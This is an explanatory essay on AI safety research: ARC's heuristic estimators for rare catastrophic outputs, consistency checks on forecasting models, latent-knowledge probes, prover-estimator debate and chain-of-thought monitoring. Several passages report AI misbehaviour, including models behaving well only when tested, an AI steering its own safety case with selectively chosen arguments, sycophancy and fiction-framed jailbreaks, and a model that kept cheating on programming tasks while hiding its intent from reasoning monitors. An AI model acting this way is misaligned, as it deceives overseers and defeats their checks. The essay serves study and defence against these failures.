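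These properties are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy the equation above by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without estimating anything else well. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider errors over a known collection of problems, where the average error should be zero and the errors shouldn't be correlated with certain simple predictors.

But this version can take more computation than a limited reasoner has. For one problem, estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, they show that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which computer scientists believe takes too long in general. The researchers suspect that any accurate estimator for the problem is equally impractical, although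 approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions.

### Estimating how often a network misbehaves

The Alignment Research Center wants to use heuristic estimators to reason about neural networks. It doesn't claim that networks reason this way themselves. Whether a network follows crude rules or plans carefully, the estimator would analyse it as a mathematical object whose average output is hard to calculate.

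*Competing with sampling* describes the intended use, in which developers build a detector that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for inputs that make catastrophe more likely, and train the model to make it less likely. To do this, they need to know how often the detector would fire, which they would usually find out by running the model on random inputs and counting. If catastrophe happens once in a billion runs, a million runs will almost certainly not include one.

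Knowing the network's structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each true once in a million runs. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this directly, but about three million are enough to measure the conditions separately. But the conditions may be linked. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The method's safety therefore depends on how well it can find such links.

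The Alignment Research Center wants estimators to be "mechanistic", which means they never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has n yes-or-no inputs, its output is estimated as 0 by default, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for its average output. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 known outputs, keep the default of 0 for the rest, and give 100/2ⁿ until it received an argument explaining why the output is always 1. This caution makes sense for a system that might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The group admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

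Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It says that for any network there is an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. With about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, its squared error should be at most

ε² × Var(output)

which is the expected squared error of sampling. The explanation can't just state the answer, because the estimator has to handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

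Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes, though. With a million runs, ε² is one in a million. If the true probability is one in ten million, an estimator that always outputs zero satisfies the bound. The Alignment Research Center hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

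### Results so far

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported mechanistic methods that are competitive with sampling on several randomly generated problems. The problems include estimating how much of a sphere remains after cutting it with random planes and keeping one side each time, and estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Another is estimating the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant, of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

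The most detailed results are about neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a particular multilayer perceptron's average output over normally distributed inputs. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

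Their method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, without running any inputs through the network. Cumulants are statistics that include the averages, the variances and covariances, and measures of how groups of three or more values vary together. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the variances and covariances are zero. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, ignoring the most complicated ones. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but usually gives a better estimate.

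For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof applies when ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments at width 256 with a more common activation function, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

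The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the networks so that the final function gave 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output depend on a probability. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling could run a network 5,695 times, so it was worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The method's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

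These results are strong evidence that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate a network's average behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because a random network hasn't learned anything. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because their guarantees apply only to random weights. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but in practice a small share of the operations took most of the running time. Estimating the behaviour of very deep, narrow or trained networks remains an open problem, and the Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

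Training makes the problem harder because it can put important information in the complicated cumulants that the method ignores. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers, says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher thinks continued failure on such cases would be a serious warning sign.

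### Whether anyone can find the explanations

An estimator is useful only if someone can find the explanation it needs, which may be as hard as understanding the network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could feasibly find the explanation by studying the finished network.

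The reply is to track the network during training. Training builds up structure in small steps, so a second algorithm could record each piece as it appears. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that this would take at most about as much computation as the training itself. Doubling the computation would be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe, but nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm on a realistic network. The approach would also be difficult for developers who start from an existing model and have no record of how it was trained.

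Critics also doubt that short explanations always exist. The programme's supporters assume that a surprising fact about a network never holds by coincidence. The Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case for this kind of assumption. It is the claim that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians believe it, but nobody seems to have found a simple heuristic argument for it. Supporters of the programme have to expect that such an argument exists or that the conjecture is false.

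### Misleading arguments

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three numbers A, B and C, each either 1 or −1. The default estimate of their sum is 0. Suppose A is 1 and the other two are −1, so the true sum is −1. A proof that A is 1 moves the estimate to 1, which is further from the truth. Someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could search for true facts like this one and leave out the rest. An AI system that helped write its own safety case would have a chance to do this.

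Christiano and colleagues don't think any estimator can avoid this completely. They aim for the weaker property that once the estimator has been given a good argument, its estimate stays close to the right value even if an adversary adds other arguments. For most number theory conjectures, they think any argument that greatly changed the accepted estimate would probably be spurious. We have no comparable body of accepted estimates for neural networks.

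*Competing with sampling* avoids part of the problem by having a fixed algorithm produce the explanation during training, so nobody chooses which arguments to include. The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation, because the conjecture requires the whole procedure to be accurate on average over training runs and questions. However, the estimates can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few runs, and a developer may deploy the model from one of those runs.

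### Explaining the wrong things

An explanation of a network can only be so long, and the network contains far more facts than anyone needs for safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation of the model might run out of time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before finding any plan by the model to deceive.

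Treating some facts as basic would save effort, but it's hard to say which ones. Accepting without explanation that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text seems harmless. But accepting that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it would defeat the purpose, because a deceptive model would also behave well when tested.

In 2025, researchers at the Center expected that the search would have to choose what was worth explaining. They now want an explanation of all the structure that training put into the network, and they leave unstructured details to the estimator, which can work through more of them when it has more computing time. Brute facts would come only from the data, and the simplest set of them should be chosen. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

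The Alignment Research Center also gives reasons for using samples to learn about the data but not about the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so developers have to measure it. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, possibly by fooling them, but it hasn't shaped users' questions that way unless someone has tampered with the data. This distinction is sensible, although the group has done little concrete work on real data. It also makes the task more ambitious, because the explanation has to cover everything the network has learned.

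Even a perfect estimate would depend on the detector that decides what counts as a catastrophe, and a model more capable than the detector might fool it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to notice when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera that shows an empty vault as full. It says that nobody has yet managed to state this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

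## Checking and constraining heuristic reasoning in practice

Heuristic estimators can't yet analyse a large language model, but anyone who can ask a model questions can check whether its answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right probabilities, but a team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one answer is wrong.

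A consistency check compares a system's answers to logically related questions, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for systems whose work people can't grade. Each check needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q that the right answers must satisfy whenever P holds. The system fails if P holds for the questions but Q doesn't hold for its answers.

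### Contradictions in chess and forecasting

Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human, scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 random positions. The scores differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

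Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to about seven. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, but fewer small ones. A low failure rate on random positions can therefore be misleading if an opponent chooses the position.

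Language models contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the results when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
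|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated strong violations of the negation check, but results on the rewording check got slightly worse. The change on Bayes' rule amounts to five of 51 sets of questions, and the researchers don't consider it significant. GPT-4 apparently learned to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general. Chance explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, so averaging over repeated answers would not have removed most of them.

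The same method works where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then changed the records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

### Measuring contradictions as a trader's profit

Some contradictions are worse than others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure each one by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the profit under their market rules is

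V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This is zero when p + q = 1. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057, even though both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The difference is reasonable, because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 is a large change in the odds.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to several language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. They then compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. The more consistent models were generally more accurate, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92. But on questions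 based on news articles, models that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate. They tested only a small set of models, and part of the correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put several related questions to a model and adjusted the answers so that no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

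A forecaster can pass many checks by answering 50% to everything. Its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes its answer. This forecaster passes seven of the ten checks listed by Paleka and colleagues, according to their formulas. But suppose exactly one of three teams will win a league. The forecaster gives each team 50%, for a total of 150%. Someone could sell it a bet on each team for 0.50, with each bet paying 1 if that team wins. The forecaster would spend 1.50 and get back 1.

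The three checks it fails compare the probability of a combined event with the probabilities of its parts. On the news questions, the profit measures for these three checks also correlated best with accuracy. This may be because a check that an uninformative answer can pass provides less information about the forecaster. Even a forecaster that passed all ten checks could be wrong about everything important. For example, if it mistakenly believed that a candidate had withdrawn from an election, it could give perfectly consistent forecasts for the wrong set of candidates.

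Developers can also use a consistency check to correct answers as the model gives them. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies this to questions about whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a short story. The model labels the statement and its negation. It then receives a prompt with the rule that the two labels must be opposite or both "unknown", and gives a final label. As with 50% forecasts, a model that always answers "unknown" passes the check.

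### Training a model to ignore irrelevant details

A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user, so it may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. A model may also refuse a harmful request until the user presents it as fiction, which is an example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both behaviors as failures of consistency.

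Their simpler method records the model's answer to the plain question. It then trains the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains the misleading part. The other method works on the model's internal activity and reduces

average of ‖h(prompt with misleading part) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h is the activity in the model being trained and h₀ is the activity in the original model. It compares the prompts only over the text they share at the end.

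The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written-out reasoning switched off. The researchers used two sets of disguised harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answers general knowledge questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
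| Complies with harmful requests, set 1 | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complies with harmful requests, set 2 | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests, set 1 | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests, set 2 | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on answers made the model much harder to trick, but it also refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals, though they didn't test this. Models that started out more sycophantic improved more. Gemma 3 27B, for example, avoided the wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time at first and about 80% of the time with either method.

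Training a smaller Gemma model on answers made its answers more consistent but pushed its internal activity for the two prompts further apart. A developer who looked only at the answers could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reacting to the misleading part.

Both methods assume that the model handles the plain prompt well. If it answers a harmful request when asked directly, the training makes it answer every disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests the model refused when plain but answered when disguised.

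The same problem affects factual questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six out of ten wordings, but the plain wording is one of the four it gets wrong. Training it to give its plain-wording answer to every wording could raise its error rate from 40% to 100%. Averaging over wordings would then no longer help, because the model would give the same wrong answer to all of them.

One of the comparisons suggests that bad training answers can make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers that the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the sycophancy examples, Gemini's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Wrong answers may not be the only reason, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers also differed in style and quality.

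Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. A user's wrong guess about a sum is irrelevant to the answer, but a user who mentions a drug allergy should get different medical advice. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, and their tests covered only some of the ways this could happen.

### Finding what a model believes

A model's internal activity may contain information that contradicts its output. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that tries to find this information by looking for something inside the model that behaves like a consistent belief. CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's internal activity for each statement and subtracts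 the average for all statements with the same answer, so that the word "Yes" or "No" itself stands out less. A simple probe then turns the result into a probability that the statement is true.

Nobody tells the probe the right answers. Training adjusts it to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is its probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its probability for the "No" statement. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe that always says 0.5. The second term penalises that probe by 0.25 and favours confident answers.

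Across five models and ten datasets, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's accuracy didn't fall. However, CCS only sorts the questions into two groups and doesn't identify which group is "Yes". The researchers evaluated it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

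These results could mean that the probe had found what the model believed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that consistency alone can't establish this. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The penalty is then

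[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

so a probe that counts words is as consistent as a probe that detects truth.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes then identified the added word perfectly, but on average the probes did no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes mostly predicted her opinion.

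In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except when they were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes learned to reproduce her wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

The prompts made Alice unusually prominent, and one of them said that everyone copied her answers. The probes may also have detected something simpler than her opinion, such as whether the same word appeared twice. But the basic problem will probably remain in more capable models. Representing what scientists, conspiracy theorists and political parties believe helps a model predict human writing, and each group's beliefs may be largely consistent.

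*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes how researchers adjust the activity before training the probe, because the most prominent feature left after adjustment may not be knowledge. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the two CCS penalties and proposes ways to measure how robust the result is. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) applies consistency rules to several attempts at the same problem. It keeps the negation rule and adds a rule that attempts reaching the same answer should get the same verdict, and another that relates the verdicts on different answers.

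These rules exclude some accidental features, but probably not the beliefs of a simulated person. If Alice thinks the answer is 12, she will approve of every attempt that reaches 12 and reject the others, even if she is wrong.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses consistency to label a whole set of questions instead of training a probe. The scalable version of its method starts with the model's own labels and splits the questions into groups. It trains the model on the labels of all but one group, uses the trained model to relabel the remaining group, fixes any contradictions, and repeats. The final labels should predict each other well. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and related methods have performed as well as training on correct labels.

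The 2026 paper attributes the success of such methods to their favouring sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability. That helps when human writing usually contains the right answer. For a popular misconception, though, the most predictable set of labels might be the misconception and everything that follows from it.

### Debate for a judge with limited time

Consistency can also help a person judge an argument that is too long to read. In AI debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides between them. In the recursive version, one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough to check.

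*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can check without reading the rest of the code.

But a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, the honest debater has one chance in 1,000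 of guessing the right range three times in a row.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the honest debater has to do. In their protocol, the prover makes a claim and the estimator says how likely it is to be true. The debate then goes like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. It has to commit to this before it sees any new probabilities.
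2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The rules compare its earlier probability with what the new ones imply.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

The prover earns s × (result − p), multiplied by a factor that grows each round. Here p is the earlier probability, and s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

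In the example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover can't find the false one either, so it picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten it gains 0.1, and the other time it loses 0.9, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. As in logical induction, the estimator's beliefs don't have to be right about every claim as long as a reasoner with limited computation can't exploit them.

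The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a sound argument by giving many of its steps a small chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being wrong, it can also assign 100% probability to exactly one of them being wrong. The conclusion then gets a probability of zero, although the estimate for each step is only slightly off.

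Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for any ε and however the errors are linked. The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10. But if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

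If d rounds follow the opening one, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. With d = 3, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step one, so training on the ten-step argument would need many more debates to produce a clear signal. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, which makes it less useful, but it remains safe because a dishonest prover still can't expect to win with a false claim. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

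The safety guarantee depends on a good enough estimator. The proof shows that one exists but constructs it using the right answers, so developers would have to find one through training. The estimator also needs a probability for every combination of sub-answers, and the bound on its size grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the protocol doesn't correct mistakes that human judges make consistently.

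An honest prover also has to answer every subclaim that might come up. A system that recognises a faulty engine from its sound, through thousands of learned associations, may be right but unable to break its judgement into claims it can defend. The protocol would give it no credit for being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be unstable, and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

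### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. This works best if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written reasons are the ones that led to the answer. A model that subtracts by combining rough numerical rules could still explain its answer with the column method taught in schools, which is a correct way to subtract but not the one the model used.

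*LogicTrack* (2026) audits written reasoning with formal logic solvers. It also uses a language model to check whether an assumption in a reasoning step conflicts with the information given. The model's instructions count a step as inconsistent even if it only introduces information that isn't in the context, which is stricter than looking for contradictions. An audit like this can catch a bad argument, but it wouldn't detect a model that decided by a quick rule and then wrote a flawless argument for the same answer.

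Researchers can test for a hidden influence by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the reasoning change together. In 2025 experiments that added hints to questions, reasoning models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The bail decisions could be tested this way too. A model might give a sensible reason for denying bail on one record and another for granting it on a worse one, and someone who read only one of the explanations would have no grounds to suspect a problem.

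Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. A model can't plan a long cyberattack in a single step, so it has to keep track of the plan somewhere, often in the text. Other work from 2025 found that models had more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without written steps. Reading the text is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a habit such as choosing the first option, which takes no planning and may never appear in the text.

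Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by training on it. In another 2025 experiment, researchers penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

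## When testing and correcting errors is not enough

Developers can run a consistency check or read a model's reasoning without a theory of why the model behaves as it does. Some researchers would make AI safe mainly through such practical methods, by training a system to reason in ways people approve of, testing it, monitoring it in use, and correcting the errors they find. This approach suits systems that run on learned rules of thumb because it doesn't require proving anything about the rules. Critics expect it to fail for systems much more capable than today's, where a single missed error could do irreversible damage.

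### Learning to reason from humans

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a version of this plan called "learning to reason from humans". He suggested training a system's reasoning directly, by having it match human demonstrations or by having people judge its steps, whereas most training leaves a system to find its own way of making decisions. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn the sanity checks people use when they aren't sure which theory of good decisions is right, and learn to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it doubts that people would approve.

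The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Dewey borrows Paul Christiano's point that a system needs only a vague idea of human preferences to know that people don't want it to kill its user. A system whose first guess is roughly right will ask people what they want instead of manipulating them, and their answers will improve the guess.

The plan works only if the steps that people judge are the ones that produce the decision. A model can learn to write acceptable text that doesn't reflect how it decides, as in the 2025 experiment on cheating. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training advanced models therefore recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This helps keep the reasoning useful as a warning sign, but a developer who does this can't use those graders to train the reasoning.

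### The case for having a theory first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want a theory of good reasoning before anyone builds systems smarter than people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that good results from extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough.

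They cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. This circuit would have passed a test for a repeating signal, but it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

Soares and Fallenstein want a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why that system should solve it. Neither requires the system itself to reason consistently. No chess program can search every line of play, so they rely on heuristics, but the full tree of possible moves defines what those heuristics approximate. Without it, we would struggle to explain why a heuristic should work in positions nobody has tried. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could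 play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. More than a century later, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree.

MIRI's highly reliable agent design programme includes work on logical uncertainty, which later led to logical induction. Researchers in the programme also study how a system could trust a successor smarter than itself. Because the successor is smarter, the system can't predict everything it will do. The system might instead argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way. This argument leads to contradictions in formal logic, and researchers have only partial solutions. The difficulty comes from formal reasoning, so making a system more consistent wouldn't remove it.

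*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments for the programme that people had often confused with one another.

| Argument | Claim | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for safety, whether or not it is the most important kind | It could speed up AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while people are so confused about what agents are | Other research also reduces confusion, and a vague theory won't help anyone design a real system |
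| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build at least one safe system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be impractical to apply |
| Prediction | An exact theory would roughly predict the behaviour of any AI system, including trained ones | The same as for precise specification |

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seem to attribute it to MIRI. The argument is the most demanding of the four because the theory would have to cover systems whose internal reasoning nobody understands.

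### Dewey's estimates and Soares's reply

Dewey thought it about 25% likely that MIRI's research would apply to advanced AI systems. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems if it matured and relatively little other alignment research was done. He was also about 75% confident that other approaches, especially learning to reason from humans, were more promising. Taking those approaches into account, he lowered the 20% estimate to about 10%.

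Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case where someone had used a complete formal description of an AI system to predict or fix a fault in it. Few AI researchers strongly supported the programme, and outside reviews of five MIRI papers left Open Philanthropy with a similar impression. He still wanted to fund some of the work, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. He conceded that learned rules might be harder to make safe in a system far more powerful than people, and that some failures won't appear in earlier systems.

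Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he didn't expect flawless code or a proof of safety. He thought that if a project to build advanced AI failed, the most likely reasons were that the system didn't work, or that its developers could easily see it was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

Soares compared the danger to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice still causes security flaws. He expected a better basic understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once. Rice and Manheim quote this as an example of the deconfusion argument.

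The C example is a good reason to be careful with early design choices, but it doesn't show that MIRI was studying the right ones. Dewey suspected that early advanced systems might resemble the machine learning of his day, and that has held up well so far. Today's language models are trained neural networks, not systems built from a theory of rational choice. That makes MIRI's research harder to apply, but learned reasoning can still be unsafe.

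### Reasoning that has to be right the first time

Alex Zhu restated MIRI's case in terms of reasoning that has to be right the first time. People usually get something new right after a few attempts, learning from each failure what they missed. Zhu wants a formal account of how a system could take a complicated new step with justified confidence and no failed attempts. Mathematicians can already do something like this with software that checks every step of a proof. Intel adopted formal verification for its chips after human checkers missed a division error in its Pentium processors.

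Zhu thought it about 85% likely that people need such an account before they can build an AI that repeatedly improves itself and is known to be safe. He thought it only about 20% likely that they need one before they can build an AI that lets people carry out a "pivotal act", an action that decisively reduces the danger. He worried mainly about a system that goes through millions or billions of rounds of acting, reviewing its plan and updating it. Any round could introduce a critical error, including an error in how the system reviews itself.

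Rohin Shah replied that this makes errors sound more dangerous than they usually are. He thinks a bad change would usually just make a powerful system perform worse. It might give the system a different goal if the system maximised an explicit utility function, but he doesn't expect powerful systems to work that way. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 well even though a bug penalised it for reaching a certain level. A competent system could also notice that a change had made it worse and undo it, or try the change on a copy first.

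Another participant brought up Eurisko, a self-modifying program that sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it. Shah answered that a system capable of general reasoning should be more careful. He also doubted that anyone should build an AI to pursue fixed values for a billion years. He would rather build one that helps people with what they want at the time and keeps learning from them, so that they can keep correcting it.

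Much of this disagreement is about how many serious errors would go uncorrected. Zhu's argument holds only if serious errors are frequent enough, or hard enough to correct, that they build up over many steps. Shah's requires someone to catch nearly all of them in time.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers try it on n cases chosen at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when

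(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

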